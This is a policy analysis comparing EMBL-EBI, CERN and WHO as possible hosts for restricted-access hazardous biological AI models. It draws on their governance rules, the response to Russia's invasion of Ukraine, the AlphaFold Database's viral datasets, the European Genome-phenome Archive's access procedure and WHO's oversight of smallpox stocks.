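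| Money | €373.6 million total income in 2025 | CHF 1,232 million from members in 2026 | About $6.9 billion for 2024 and 2025 together |
| Largest contributor | Germany, 20.6% of ordinary contributions | Germany, 20.4% of members' contributions | Traditionally the United States |

CERN lists its current members in *Our Member States* and publishes their contributions in its scale for 2026. The WHO budget is an estimate from Rustavi 2's *Argentina says it will withdraw from the World Health Organization, echoing Trump*, and WHO has since made deep cuts. The sums pay for very different things, so they are little help in judging which organization could best afford a secure computing service.

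It is uncertain whether the United States is still a member of WHO. WHO's Constitution has no withdrawal clause, and the United States is the only member that reserved a right to leave, provided it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for that year. It gave notice in January 2025 and the year has passed, but the dues are still unpaid. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that in May 2026 the Assembly agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt of about $280 million remained. Suspending the vote makes sense only if the United States is still a member.

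Argentina followed the United States out of WHO but, unlike the United States, had not reserved the right to withdraw. The Assembly "noted" its notice of withdrawal, as BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026) reported, but the same compromise text declined to recognise the departure formally, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina’s Withdrawal*. WHO was similarly vague when seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, classing them as "inactive", according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*. Geneva Solutions' *Daily Brief* counted 192 remaining members when the 2026 Assembly opened, and that count is a better guide to who will take part than formal membership status.

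The American position matters because important developers, including the makers of Evo 2, are based in the United States. The United States is not a member of WHO, EMBL or CERN, so moving the host from WHO to either European laboratory would not make it a member of the host organization. The US National Institutes of Health supplied about €11 million of EMBL's external grants in 2025, which is more than each of 24 of the 29 members paid in ordinary contributions, but these grants do not give the United States a vote in EMBL's Council.

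A government can gain influence beyond its vote by giving extra money. The United Kingdom, where EMBL-EBI is based, contributed an extra €10.9 million in 2025, including money for the institute's data infrastructure. Under the EMBL Agreement, a member state can make a gift on top of its contribution unless two thirds of the states voting find it inconsistent with EMBL's purposes. A rich member could therefore offer to pay for a secure service, and opponents would need a two-thirds majority to refuse the money. The service would still need a place in EMBL's budget, but its survival might come to depend on one government. EMBL can accept gifts from companies and foundations only if two thirds of the states voting approve.

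### Access without a vote

For most purposes, scientists can use EMBL even if their government has no seat on its Council. Anyone can use EMBL's open databases, and nearly a third of its personnel are nationals of non-member states. About 30% of its 823 scientific visitors in 2025 came from outside the member states.

The host of a restricted model would want an enforceable agreement with the user's institution. Under Article IV of the EMBL Agreement, "formal co-operation" with a non-member state, or with a national body in one, needs the unanimous approval of the members present and voting. The Council sets the terms "in each case according to the circumstances", which makes it hard to approve a whole class of institutions in one vote. A standing arrangement with a government laboratory in a non-member state would probably count as formal co-operation, so one member could block it, though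 a one-off contract for a single user might not count.

EMBL's Director-General could invite any of three virologists with equally good projects, one at a public institute in Brazil, one at a Nigerian university and one at a state laboratory in China, as a visiting scientist under the Council's general conditions, even though none of their governments belongs to EMBL. If EMBL wanted a formal agreement first, the Chinese virologist would be the most exposed to a veto, because she works for the state and some members might see her government as a rival. The Nigerian virologist might find it hardest to show the grants and connections that a checker looks for. Experts described this bias to Carter and Butchello.

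Governments outside Europe, such as Nigeria's or Brazil's, could seek a closer relationship with EMBL. EMBL's *Member states* describes an associate scheme, introduced in 2003, that gives non-European countries access to all programmes and services for a reduced contribution. Associates can observe Council meetings but cannot vote, so Nigeria or Brazil would pay for their scientists' access without a vote on the rules. Australia joined in 2008 and paid €4.1 million in 2025. Argentina was an associate from 2014 to 2020, and no other country has replaced it.

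Associate members of CERN can pay more than some full members, but only full members vote in its Council. Brazil and India, both associates, are due to pay CHF 10.95 million and CHF 18.9 million in 2026. Six full members are due to pay less than Brazil, and 11 less than India. Nigeria and China are neither members nor associates. A state without either status can sign a co-operation agreement, as Kazakhstan did in 2018, but agreeing the practical terms may take much longer. In 2026 the Kazakh government was still discussing a draft protocol on how its scientists would take part, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to expand scientists’ participation in CERN programs*.

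At WHO, Brazil, Nigeria and China each have a vote equal to Germany's in the Assembly. They do not always have a seat on the smaller Executive Board, and China did not have one in February 2026. A vote would not get any of the three virologists into the system, because a WHO access committee could refuse them as easily as an EMBL one could. The vote would let their governments help decide which reasons for refusal were acceptable and press for a change after an unfair decision. That matters more than access to a government that expects its scientists to be refused repeatedly, though not to a scientist with an outbreak to study.

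### CERN, EMBL and the war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested whether science organizations can stay out of politics. Russia was not a member of CERN, but it was an observer on the Council, and about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there. The Council's first measures, listed in CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), began on 8 March 2022, when it condemned the invasion, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. Later that month it stopped granting positions to new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes, and endorsed management's decision to suspend exchanges of money, materials and staff.

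CERN's agreements with Russia and Belarus ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave notice. In December 2023, the Council decided to let both expire, Belarus's in June 2024 and Russia's on 30 November 2024 (CERN 2023). Russian scientists could stay if they worked for an institution in another country.

Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reported that about 90 scientists found new employers in Europe or the United States so that they could remain, and roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN and its partners also had to replace Russian contributions of CHF 2.3 million a year for running experiments and CHF 50 million, spread over time, for upgrades.

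The Council treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) differently. JINR, in Dubna, north of Moscow, is an intergovernmental organization with 16 member countries, but Russia supplies most of its money. CERN suspended JINR's observer status and new joint projects in March 2022. A March 2024 vote to end CERN's agreement with JINR fell short of the necessary two thirds, and Germany's abstention was decisive, according to T-invariant (2024), an independent Russian science publication. CERN's *Two-hundred-and-seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records the final decision that June not to terminate the agreement. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), citing T-invariant, reported that 13 of the 23 members had voted to end it, three short of the 16 needed. JINR still takes part in CERN's work under the limits imposed in 2022, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated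 to JINR*.

Scientists at CERN were divided too. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of its large experiments, told Physics Today that JINR worked with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for helping the military. Hannes Jung, a German physicist, wanted to keep communication open, and critics of the break thought it went against CERN's history of international co-operation. Both sides had a point about CERN's purpose, and governments made the decision because no scientific committee could settle it.

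Voting rules had a large effect on the result. CERN's agreement with JINR renews by default, so a minority of members could keep it in force against the wishes of most. A host for hazardous models should avoid that arrangement, because a partner that most members had come to distrust could keep its access for another five years. It would be safer for access to lapse unless the members renewed it.

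CERN let departing doctoral students use its data for another year to finish their theses, which was humane and carried little risk with particle-physics data. But a host of hazardous biological models that lost confidence in an institution would have to close that institution's accounts the same day. CERN's practice of judging people by their employer and not by their nationality would carry over well. An employer can sign an agreement and answer for its staff, whereas a rule based on nationality would shut out people who had left a country because they opposed its government.

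EMBL did much less. Its statement, dated March 2022 in its archive (EMBL, 2022), strongly condemned the invasion and reaffirmed open scientific co-operation across borders, but announced no measures. Russia was not a member, and scientists there could use EMBL's open databases like anyone else. This is weak evidence that EMBL can stay out of politics, because it had much less to decide than CERN did. Hosting a model with a list of approved users would force EMBL to make the kind of decision that divided CERN.

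Russia's wars would have been harder to handle if Russia had been a full member. Russia belongs to the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF), an X-ray source in Grenoble, whose Council met about the invasion in March 2022. ESRF (2022) reported that the Russian side declined to attend and that the Council condemned the invasion "with the exception of the Russian Member". Russia still takes part in ITER, the international fusion project in southern France, because the rules do not let members expel a member, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). EMBL can expel a state by a two-thirds vote of all members, but only for failing its obligations under the Agreement, and attacking a country outside EMBL does not clearly count as such a failure.

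### Legitimacy, speed and secrecy

The case for WHO is that nearly all governments have a vote there. If somebody used a stolen model to start a pandemic, the disease would reach countries that had no say in how the host guarded it. People who bear a serious risk have a fair claim to influence the institution that controls it, most practically through their governments. EMBL's members are almost all European, so hosting the models there would leave most of the people at risk without a representative.

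This argument is strongest for setting the rules. Governments can reasonably claim a say in which models count as hazardous and which grounds for refusing an applicant are fair. The case for letting every government choose individual applicants or read the security logs is much weaker.

Even for setting the rules, a vote at WHO is an imperfect substitute for public consent. Nigeria has the same vote as Malta despite its much larger population, and some governments do not answer to their own people. States suspected of having weapons programmes would help write safeguards designed partly against them. The United States, which has many model developers, would probably not take part. But EMBL also gives states equal votes regardless of population, and the United States is not a member of EMBL or CERN. These objections therefore weaken WHO's claim to speak for everyone but do not strengthen EMBL's.

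Defenders of a smaller host can answer that broad consent is slow. WHO's members adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, but disagreement between rich and developing countries has held up an essential part of it. *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid hantavirus, Ebola crises* (Hürriyet Daily News, May 2026) reported that negotiators expected to need another year. CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

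The comparison favours CERN unfairly, because suspending an observer is much simpler than agreeing a treaty. CERN took almost two years to decide to end its agreement with Russia, and it never reached the majority needed to end the one with JINR. EMBL's Council normally meets twice a year, though it can hold extraordinary sessions, and EMBL says several Council votes need unanimity or a two-thirds majority. When a decision needs unanimity, any of the 29 member states can block it, so the Council might well be slower than WHO's Assembly acting by majority. WHO's Executive Board has 34 members, only slightly more than EMBL's Council, but it avoided taking a position on the American withdrawal, so a small body does not necessarily decide quickly when its members would rather not decide.

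A smaller membership should make secrets easier to keep, because fewer governments see the documents, but EMBL's Council could still have 58 delegates in the room, plus advisers, and each delegation reports to its government. CERN voted on JINR in closed session, and the official record gives only the outcome, but the vote count still reached the press. A host would do better to give security details only to the few staff who need them, and not to its council. WHO could do the same, although member states that had voted for a secure system would then have to trust people whose work they could not see.

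The firmer advantage of a small organization is control over who joins. CERN admits a new member only if every existing member agrees, so any member can block a state it would not trust with sensitive information. WHO must accept any United Nations member that wants to join.

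## EMBL-EBI's record with open and restricted data

EMBL's members can choose which governments to admit, but a host's daily work is with scientists and files, and EMBL-EBI has decades of experience with both. Most of its databases are open to anyone, including the AlphaFold Database, its best-known work with AI. It also helps to run the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA), which keeps human genetic data that only approved researchers can download. The EGA is less famous than the AlphaFold Database, but running it is much more like hosting a hazardous model.

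### The AlphaFold Database

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Working out the shape in a laboratory is slow and expensive. AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, predicts it from the sequence of amino acids. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI opened the AlphaFold Database in July 2021 to give biologists ready-made predictions. The database grew from about 360,000 structures, covering 20 much-studied species, to more than 214 million by September 2023 (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*).

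DeepMind ran the model that produced those predictions. EMBL-EBI helped to organize them, connect them to other biological databases and make them easy to find. The licence lets anyone reuse the data, even commercially, if they credit the source. A university with a fast connection could download the whole collection in about two and a half days. The complete copy is on Google's cloud service, and EMBL-EBI's public file server holds only part of it.

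The AlphaFold database stores protein structures that DeepMind predicted in advance, so its users never run the model. EMBL-EBI therefore does not have to protect model weights, monitor queries for misuse or assess applicants. Restricting access to AlphaFold 2 would achieve little anyway, because DeepMind published its code and scientists can run it on their own proteins.

Varadi and colleagues argue that the database is still useful because many biologists lack the skills to run the software, and because repeatedly computing the same structures wastes time and energy. Looking up a structure takes seconds, while predicting it can take hours. The database had more than 3.4 million users in 190 countries by March 2026, according to EMBL's press release *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. EMBL-EBI is clearly good at making a model's results widely available. That experience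 is valuable, but the host of a hazardous model would have to refuse access to most people.

### Who decides access to AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. According to the request form, Google's *AlphaFold 3*, the weights are free for non-commercial use, but Google grants access at its "sole discretion". Google aims to reply within two or three business days, and people may use the weights only if they received them directly from Google. Scientists who do not need the weights can use AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial work that offers a narrower choice of molecules. EMBL-EBI has no evident part in deciding who gets the weights or what the server offers.

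DeepMind also made its own assessment of the biosecurity risk. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, report that the company consulted more than 50 experts over the years of AlphaFold's development, in fields from virology to national security. Its staff wrote an ethics and safety assessment with some of these experts, which an internal council reviewed. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially raise the risk compared with structure-prediction tools already available to anyone. As a screening experiment, they blocked a small number of viral protein sequences on AlphaFold Server and asked other researchers for comments.

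This review was more thorough than most developers of biological models seem to carry out, but DeepMind was assessing its own product and chose whom to consult. The controls on the weights are also a weak biosecurity measure. DeepMind had already decided the model was safe to release, and the ban on commercial use suggests Google was protecting its business at least as much as the public. A reply within three days leaves little time for the checks that Carter and Butchello recommend at their highest risk level. Once scientists have the weights, only the terms of use control what they do with them.

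DeepMind also makes these decisions itself for its newer systems. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), which Google DeepMind published in July with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, says that DeepMind is giving "trusted researchers", whom it picks, access to its latest AI systems to help them design vaccines and other countermeasures. DeepMind's long partnership with EMBL-EBI might have made the institute a natural place to put a restricted model, but a company with its own security teams and data centres has little need for an outside host. Universities are much more likely to need one.

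### Viral structures arrive in the database

For its first few years the AlphaFold Database contained no viral proteins. That changed on 17 February 2026, the date that EMBL-EBI (2026) gives for its announcement that outside groups could now contribute large datasets. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* lists the first arrivals. Most of the structures, over 17 million, belong to bacteria, and a smaller set covers parasites that cause neglected tropical diseases. The viral structures came from two sources:

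- the Big Fantastic Virus Database (BFVD), from Martin Steinegger's laboratory at Seoul National University, with more than 350,000 structures;
- Viro3D, from the Centre for Virus Research at the University of Glasgow, with more than 85,000 proteins from over 4,400 viruses.

EMBL-EBI requires dataset contributors to have made the predictions with AlphaFold 2 and to give a strong scientific justification for including them. Anyone unsure whether their data qualify can email the database team. The announcement doesn't mention a biosecurity review, though EMBL-EBI may have carried one out. The conditions also don't state whether the team would ever refuse a dataset on safety grounds.

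The process has not yet been tested much, because the team already knew at least one of the contributors. Steinegger co-wrote both the 2023 paper on the database and the newer *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025). A harder test would be a large viral dataset from a group that nobody at EMBL-EBI had worked with.

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed Biosecurity Data Levels in the same month. Their proposal puts the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes in BDL-1, the lowest level with required controls. All of Viro3D would fall in BDL-1, since it covers human and animal viruses. Only part of BFVD would, because it samples viruses in general and presumably includes many that infect only bacteria. EMBL-EBI therefore made material freely available through one of the most popular databases in biology just as biosecurity researchers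 were proposing to restrict the same type of material.

The easiest defence of EMBL-EBI is that the proposal covers only new data. *BFVD* (Kim, Levy Karin and colleagues, 2024) published its collection in November 2024. The University of Glasgow's *Scientists launch world's most comprehensive human virus protein database* (2025) announced Viro3D as a free, searchable resource the following September. Both sets were already public, so the scheme would not have applied to them even if governments had adopted it.

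This defence works for these two datasets but not for later ones, because collections made from now on would be new data. *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses in the Era of AI* (Lytras, Ghafari and Grove, 2026) counts eight large collections of viral structures and estimates that research groups produced about 4.4 million predictions in a single year. In March 2026, EMBL-EBI, DeepMind, the chip company NVIDIA and Seoul National University added 1.7 million predicted structures of protein complexes, each made of two copies of one protein, to the AlphaFold Database. They gave priority to 20 much-studied species and to organisms on WHO's list of priority pathogens. The press release does not specify whether any of those pathogens are viruses or mention a biosecurity review.

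Virologists also have a strong case that they need open structures. Laboratories had worked out about 34,000 viral structures by experiment, but Lytras and colleagues report that around a quarter of them came from two viruses, HIV and the virus that causes COVID-19. Kim and colleagues wrote that the lack of viral sequences in the AlphaFold Database was "severely limiting their study". Joe Grove, who leads Viro3D and co-wrote the review with Lytras, called the added structures an "invaluable stockpile of molecular knowledge" for tackling existing and new viruses.

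So far the evidence for medical benefit is better for AlphaFold in general than for the viral collections. Griffin and colleagues describe how an Oxford team combined AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory images to find the full structure of a malaria protein and show where transmission-blocking antibodies attach to it, which could help with a vaccine. The Viro3D finding that the Glasgow team highlighted is about evolution. It suggests that a protein that helps the COVID-19 virus infect cells may have come from an ancestor of today's herpesviruses. The team expects faster vaccine and drug design to follow, which is plausible but had not yet happened when Viro3D launched.

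Restricting predicted structures might also achieve little while the sequences stay open, because a person with a rented computer can often predict a viral protein's structure from its sequence in minutes. The finished collections do save some work. Many viral proteins have few known relatives, which makes AlphaFold's predictions unreliable, and Kim and colleagues improved their predictions by searching an unusually large body of genetic data for more relatives. A cleaned and labelled collection is also more convenient for training a new model. But the researchers who fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses used sequences, so it is not clear how much structures alone would help.

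On this evidence, EMBL-EBI's decision to accept the two collections was reasonable. They were already public, they contain no laboratory measurements of how dangerous a virus is, and virologists had good reasons to want them. The entry conditions are the weak point. A short question about misuse would take contributors a few minutes, and the team could send the rare worrying answer to someone with the right expertise.

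### Why the database left viruses out at first

Neither partner seems to have explained publicly why viruses were missing for so long. Varadi and colleagues list them among the gaps in the database, along with proteins that were too short or too long or that contained unusual amino acids, and add only that these limitations were "under discussion".

Viruses might have been left out for a technical reason. AlphaFold works partly by comparing a protein with related ones in other organisms, and viruses evolve so fast that their relatives can be hard to recognize. However, Lytras and colleagues also report that AlphaFold 2 performs well on viral proteins in general. Even if some predictions were poor, adding a warning or relying on the confidence scores the database already provides would be easier to justify than leaving out every virus.

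The other obvious explanation is that Google DeepMind held viruses back as a precaution. DeepMind (2022) consulted more than 30 experts, in fields including security and ethics, before releasing AlphaFold, and it later chose viral proteins for its screening experiment on AlphaFold Server. Both facts fit this explanation, but they are circumstantial, and the technical difficulties could have been reason enough.

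The reason the database left out viruses matters when judging EMBL-EBI as a possible host. If the partners excluded them for safety, they dropped the precaution in 2026 without explaining what had changed. If the reason was technical, the database never had a biosecurity policy on viruses. Scientists can accept not knowing the reason because the database is open to everyone. But a host that closed or opened a hazardous model without giving a reason would soon lose the trust of the scientists it turned away or of the governments worried about misuse.

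### BioAIrepo, a repository for open models

Nine days after the AlphaFold announcement, EMBL-EBI introduced a service that stores models themselves. EMBL-EBI's *BioAIrepo* describes it as a pilot repository where life scientists can openly share their AI work, including model weights, descriptions, other data files and links to the datasets behind a model. It is currently a collection in BioStudies, an existing EMBL-EBI database. EMBL-EBI plans to develop a standard way of documenting models and make them easier to submit.

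The first models cover subjects that do not sound dangerous: microscopy, protein structure determination, the analysis of large sets of molecular measurements, and splicing, the step in which cells cut and rejoin RNA. EMBL-EBI refers contributors to three sets of standards for transparent reporting and machine-readable descriptions. These standards help other scientists find a model and judge its quality, but they are not meant to identify misuse.

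BioAIrepo, the closest EMBL-EBI has come to hosting models, publishes them. Publishing a hazardous model by mistake would be much more serious than an error in the AlphaFold Database. In 2022 the database's partners found that a software bug had spoiled about 4% of its predicted structures, and they fixed the problem by replacing the files. Replacing a hazardous model with a safer one would not affect copies people already had.

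Because the service is still a pilot, EMBL-EBI could easily add a safeguard before submissions grow. The submission form could ask about the signs that Hanke and colleagues say should trigger a review before training. EMBL-EBI would still need someone to judge the answers and somewhere to send any model that should not be public. As far as its published plans show, it has neither for biosecurity.

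### What EMBL's AI strategy leaves out

BioAIrepo follows from the Science AI Strategy that EMBL published in February 2025 (EMBL, 2025). The strategy proposed model repositories and new ways to share models "openly and more effectively". The working group of EMBL scientists who wrote it argue that open data and software made recent progress in AI possible, and that large companies now threaten this openness by keeping more of their research closed. They write that EMBL should defend open science and keep setting an example with "fully open AI models".

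The strategy accepts that some commercial partners will want to keep their work closed, but prefers that they do so only for a limited time. It also lists agreement with EMBL's open science practices as a consideration in choosing partners. A developer that wanted EMBL to keep a hazardous model closed indefinitely would be a poor match on both counts. EMBL could make an exception, but that would go against the direction its own scientists recommended.

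The strategy's one-paragraph section on ethics covers the governance, sharing and reuse of data, transparency about models and their predictions, and respect for individual rights. The strategy does not mention misuse, biosecurity or dual-use research. It proposes that training for managers cover the balance between "risks and ethical considerations", but does not specify the risks.

This omission is limited evidence, because the strategy is a plan for doing better science with AI, and EMBL's open science policy lets the Director-General make exceptions for security. But the topic was not obscure by then. DeepMind, EMBL's most prominent partner in AI, had published its biosecurity assessment of AlphaFold 3 nine months earlier and had been considering the subject since 2020. An organization that expected to look after dangerous models would probably have mentioned it.

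EMBL showed more interest in restricted access, though mainly for health data, in *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025), a response to the European Commission. It asked for trusted environments where scientists could work with sensitive data across borders, with safeguards to protect that data, avoid bias and promote ethical integrity.

In the same response, EMBL told the Commission that many open biological databases depend on short-term grants, sometimes from a single funder, and called this a source of "operational fragility". A secure service for hazardous models would be more expensive to run and harder to interrupt. If an open database lost its funding, other institutions could copy it and keep it running, but the host of a closed model would have to find a successor it trusted or destroy the weights.

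The strategy does describe one ability a host would need. EMBL wants to test AI models rigorously to learn what they can and cannot do, and it can check their predictions in its own laboratories. Measuring whether a model has dangerous capabilities takes similar skills. EMBL has not proposed such tests, and its duty to publish its own results would make them legally awkward. However, few of the other possible hosts have biologists and AI specialists working so closely together.

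### The European Genome-phenome Archive

EMBL-EBI's experience with closed material comes mostly from human genetics. It launched the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA) in 2008 to hold results from the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a project that searched many people's genomes for variants linked to disease. Such data can identify the people who gave them, so they could not be published openly. According to EGA's *About*, the archive became a joint project with the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona through a memorandum in 2013 and a formal agreement in 2016. By 2021 it held more than 4,500 studies from nearly a thousand institutions.

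The institution that supplies a dataset keeps control over who can use it. It appoints a data access committee, which may be the group that ran the original study or people acting for it, and this committee decides on every request. According to an older EGA page, the archive itself never makes these decisions. It stores the files and releases them to the people a committee has approved.

For example, a geneticist at a hospital in Lisbon might want data that the Sanger Institute, a large genomics centre near Cambridge, has placed in the archive. Her request would go roughly like this:

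1. She finds the study on the EGA website. Anyone can read the description, but the files are closed.
2. She registers for an EGA account, and the archive's helpdesk validates it.
3. She applies to Sanger, not to the EGA. The Sanger Institute's *eDAM2*, a guide to its online application system, sends applicants there once they have a working account.
4. Sanger's committee considers who she is, why she needs the data and whether the project fits what the donors agreed to.
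5. Her hospital signs a data access agreement with Sanger that sets out what she may do with the files.
6. The committee approves the request, and she downloads the files from the EGA.

Committees carry out the fourth and fifth steps differently. EGA's *Best Practices* suggests that they look for an institutional email address, search for the applicant's publications or LinkedIn profile, and confirm that the employer exists and that the applicant still works there. A committee asks the applicant to agree to the terms to make sure that the project respects the donors' consent. These checks are sensible but fairly light. The EGA acknowledges that committees have no common procedural standards and that their reviews can be inconsistent as a result.

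The EGA wants committees to answer first requests in under two weeks. If they do not, the EGA and scientific journals may send reminders, and the EGA may eventually withdraw the dataset. Nobody seems to have published how long the committees take, so it is hard to tell whether they avoid the long delays of the NIH's committees. The EGA is not evidence that a science organization can process requests quickly, because the committees process them, not EGA staff.

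### Protecting donors and stopping attackers

The EGA shows that EMBL-EBI can keep other institutions' data closed for many years while separate committees decide who may use it. This division of responsibility would suit EMBL, because its treaty is a poor basis for security decisions. But the committees were set up to protect privacy, which is a different problem from preventing an attack.

| | EGA data | A hazardous model |
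|---|---|---|
| People at risk | The donors in the study | Anyone whom a pathogen could reach |
| Main question for the committee | Does the project fit the donors' consent? | Could this user or project cause serious harm? |
| What an approved user gets | A copy of the files | Checked results only |
| After a leak | The supplier can work out whose data were in the files | Nobody can say in advance who is at risk |

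An EGA committee can compare a proposed project with the uses that donors agreed to in their consent forms. A hazardous model has no equivalent document, because the people it puts at risk have not agreed to any uses and nobody could ask them all. Another body would have to decide which purposes were acceptable and write them down before a committee could apply them.

The committee's checks also work better against carelessness than against malice. A geneticist who might expose donors' data by accident usually has a job and a reputation to lose, so a signed agreement gives her a strong reason to be careful. Someone planning to make a pathogen would readily sign the same agreement. Checking applicants' publications and employment would stop impostors and people with no scientific connections, but not a qualified scientist with bad intentions or a state laboratory that could give its staff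 perfect credentials.

Inconsistency between committees is also a bigger problem for models than for genetic data. If one committee is too lenient with genetic data, the harm falls mostly on the donors in its own studies. But several hazardous models might have similar abilities, so a user refused by one committee could apply to another, and the protection would be only as good as the most lenient committee. A host could reduce this risk by requiring all committees to use the same criteria and share their refusals, although sharing refusals would be unfair to applicants rejected by mistake.

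The supplier is also a less obvious choice to decide who gets access. A research institution knows its donors' consent forms better than anyone else. The developer of a hazardous model knows how the model works but may know little about biosecurity, and it might want as many scientists as possible to use and cite its work. People also leave small laboratories. The EGA asks committee members who leave their institutions to name a replacement, and warns that the archive may otherwise apply the wrong permissions. If a hazardous model came from a doctoral student and a supervisor who had both moved on, there might be nobody to judge access requests.

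The archive's deadline is also poorly suited to hazardous models. Committees that reply slowly risk having their dataset withdrawn, which makes sense when the main danger is that useful data will go unused. With a hazardous model, a committee might need several weeks to understand an unusual project, and a penalty for delay could encourage it to approve or refuse the request without much thought.

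### From downloads to locked computing

The most important difference is that the archive gives the geneticist a copy of the data once her request is approved. The committee still has a contract with her hospital and can refuse future requests, but neither it nor the EGA can see what happens on her computer. If EMBL-EBI released a model's weights the same way, it would lose control of them after the first approval. To protect a hazardous model, it would need a trusted research environment instead.

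Part of the archive's work would still be useful. According to EGA's *Submission FAQ*, files are encrypted during submission, and the archive processes them in a secure computing facility. The staff already validate accounts, sign agreements with suppliers and connect applicants with the right committee. They could use the same procedures to receive a model from a university and keep it closed, but running it for outsiders would be new work.

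That work would need a lot of computing power, which companies have supplied for EMBL-EBI's largest AI projects. DeepMind computed the original AlphaFold predictions, and NVIDIA provided the infrastructure for the protein complex predictions, which would take around 17 million hours on specialized chips to recompute. In its AI strategy, EMBL expects to get more computing power through partnerships with technology companies and national supercomputing centres. Such partnerships suit open science because a partner can do a calculation once and hand over the results. A partner running a hazardous model would have the weights on its own premises, so EMBL-EBI would have to trust that partner's staff and security as much as its own.

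The EGA has been spreading its work across more institutions since 2022, when Finland, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden became the first countries to join a federated version of the archive. More than 20 other nodes were preparing to join. This is a sensible way to give researchers access to human data across borders while respecting national laws. It would be a bad way to store model weights, because each institution with a copy would be another place to steal them from. Institutions could still share the work of checking applicants while one well-protected site held the model.

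## WHO's record in overseeing dangerous biology

WHO's longest experience with dangerous material is with smallpox. It writes the rules for the last known stocks of the virus, and two government laboratories store them and run the experiments. The organization therefore does some of a host's tasks and leaves the rest to states, which makes smallpox the best evidence of how WHO might govern a hazardous AI model.

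### The last stocks of smallpox virus

Smallpox killed between a quarter and a third of the people it infected (Tanne, 2005, *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*). WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two years earlier, the virus had killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. Her death gave governments a reason to reduce the number of laboratories that kept the virus.

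Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, or gave them up. WHO compiled a library of strains and divided it equally between two sites, according to The Independent. The two repositories, as WHO calls them, are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

The Director-General's report to the 2019 Assembly, WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), sets out the main rules:

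- Scientists may work with live virus only in the maximum-containment laboratory of one of the two repositories, and only with WHO's permission beforehand.
- Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to produce live virus from its DNA.
- No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome.

A laboratory can easily tell whether it is complying, because the rules concern one virus and a percentage. Hazardous models would need rules based on measured capabilities, which WHO has no experience writing.

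### From proposal to permission

A team at CDC that wanted to test a new drug on live smallpox virus would go through roughly these steps:

1. The team writes a proposal. A drug company can take part by working with CDC or VECTOR.
2. A scientific subcommittee of WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research reviews it.
3. The full committee assesses it, along with the progress of existing projects, at a meeting that WHO normally holds once a year.
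4. The WHO Secretariat, meaning the Director-General's staff, approves or refuses it.
5. The team does the work in Atlanta and reports to the committee. The committee's reports go to the Health Assembly every year.

WHO's accounts differ on who approves projects. According to its summary of the committee's 2014 meeting, the subcommittee does, but in the 2019 report the committee assesses projects and the Secretariat approves them. In practice, the experts seem to do the screening. The subcommittee had approved only extensions of existing projects for 2013 and 2014, and the one new proposal was not approved.

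The system handles very few requests. The committee assessed 10 proposals in 2018, all for continuing work, and 12 in October 2023, according to WHO's *根除天花* (2024), the Chinese text of the Director-General's report to the Executive Board. A committee that meets once a year can manage a dozen proposals from two laboratories it knows well. A useful hazardous model could attract more than a dozen applicants in a week, many from institutions that no committee member had heard of. A virologist facing an outbreak also could not wait for the next annual meeting.

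Committee members serve in a personal capacity and come from all of WHO's regions, but most have close links to governments or to the field they oversee. WHO lists 17 members. The chair works for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, another member works at the German army's institute of microbiology, and another used to direct an American biodefence centre. Only one of the 17 works in Africa. CDC and VECTOR each have a permanent representative, and the person who represented CDC in 2021 has since retired from the agency and become an ordinary member.

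The people who judge smallpox experiments belong to the same small community as the people who propose them. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since few people understand the virus without having worked with it or for a government concerned about it. A committee for hazardous models would draw on a larger pool of biologists and AI researchers, though many would have ties to the developers.

### When the Assembly overruled its experts

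The clearest refusal came from governments. WHO's committee recommended letting both repositories insert a gene for a green fluorescent marker into the smallpox virus, to help test possible drugs. According to Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox*, the committee also wanted to let other laboratories work with fragments of up to 20% of the genome. WHO still had to approve both ideas. WHO (2004) reports that the committee had sent its questions about genetic engineering to WHO's biosafety advisers and then to a separate expert committee for "final adjudication".

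Governments objected to the plans at the 2005 Assembly. WHO then withdrew the approval and made the committee more transparent and more balanced between regions, according to the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists that campaigns for the destruction of the virus. Third World Network's *Update on smallpox virus destruction* (2010) reports that the Assembly resolved in 2007 that research should not involve any genetic engineering of the virus. The 20% limit is still in WHO's rules.

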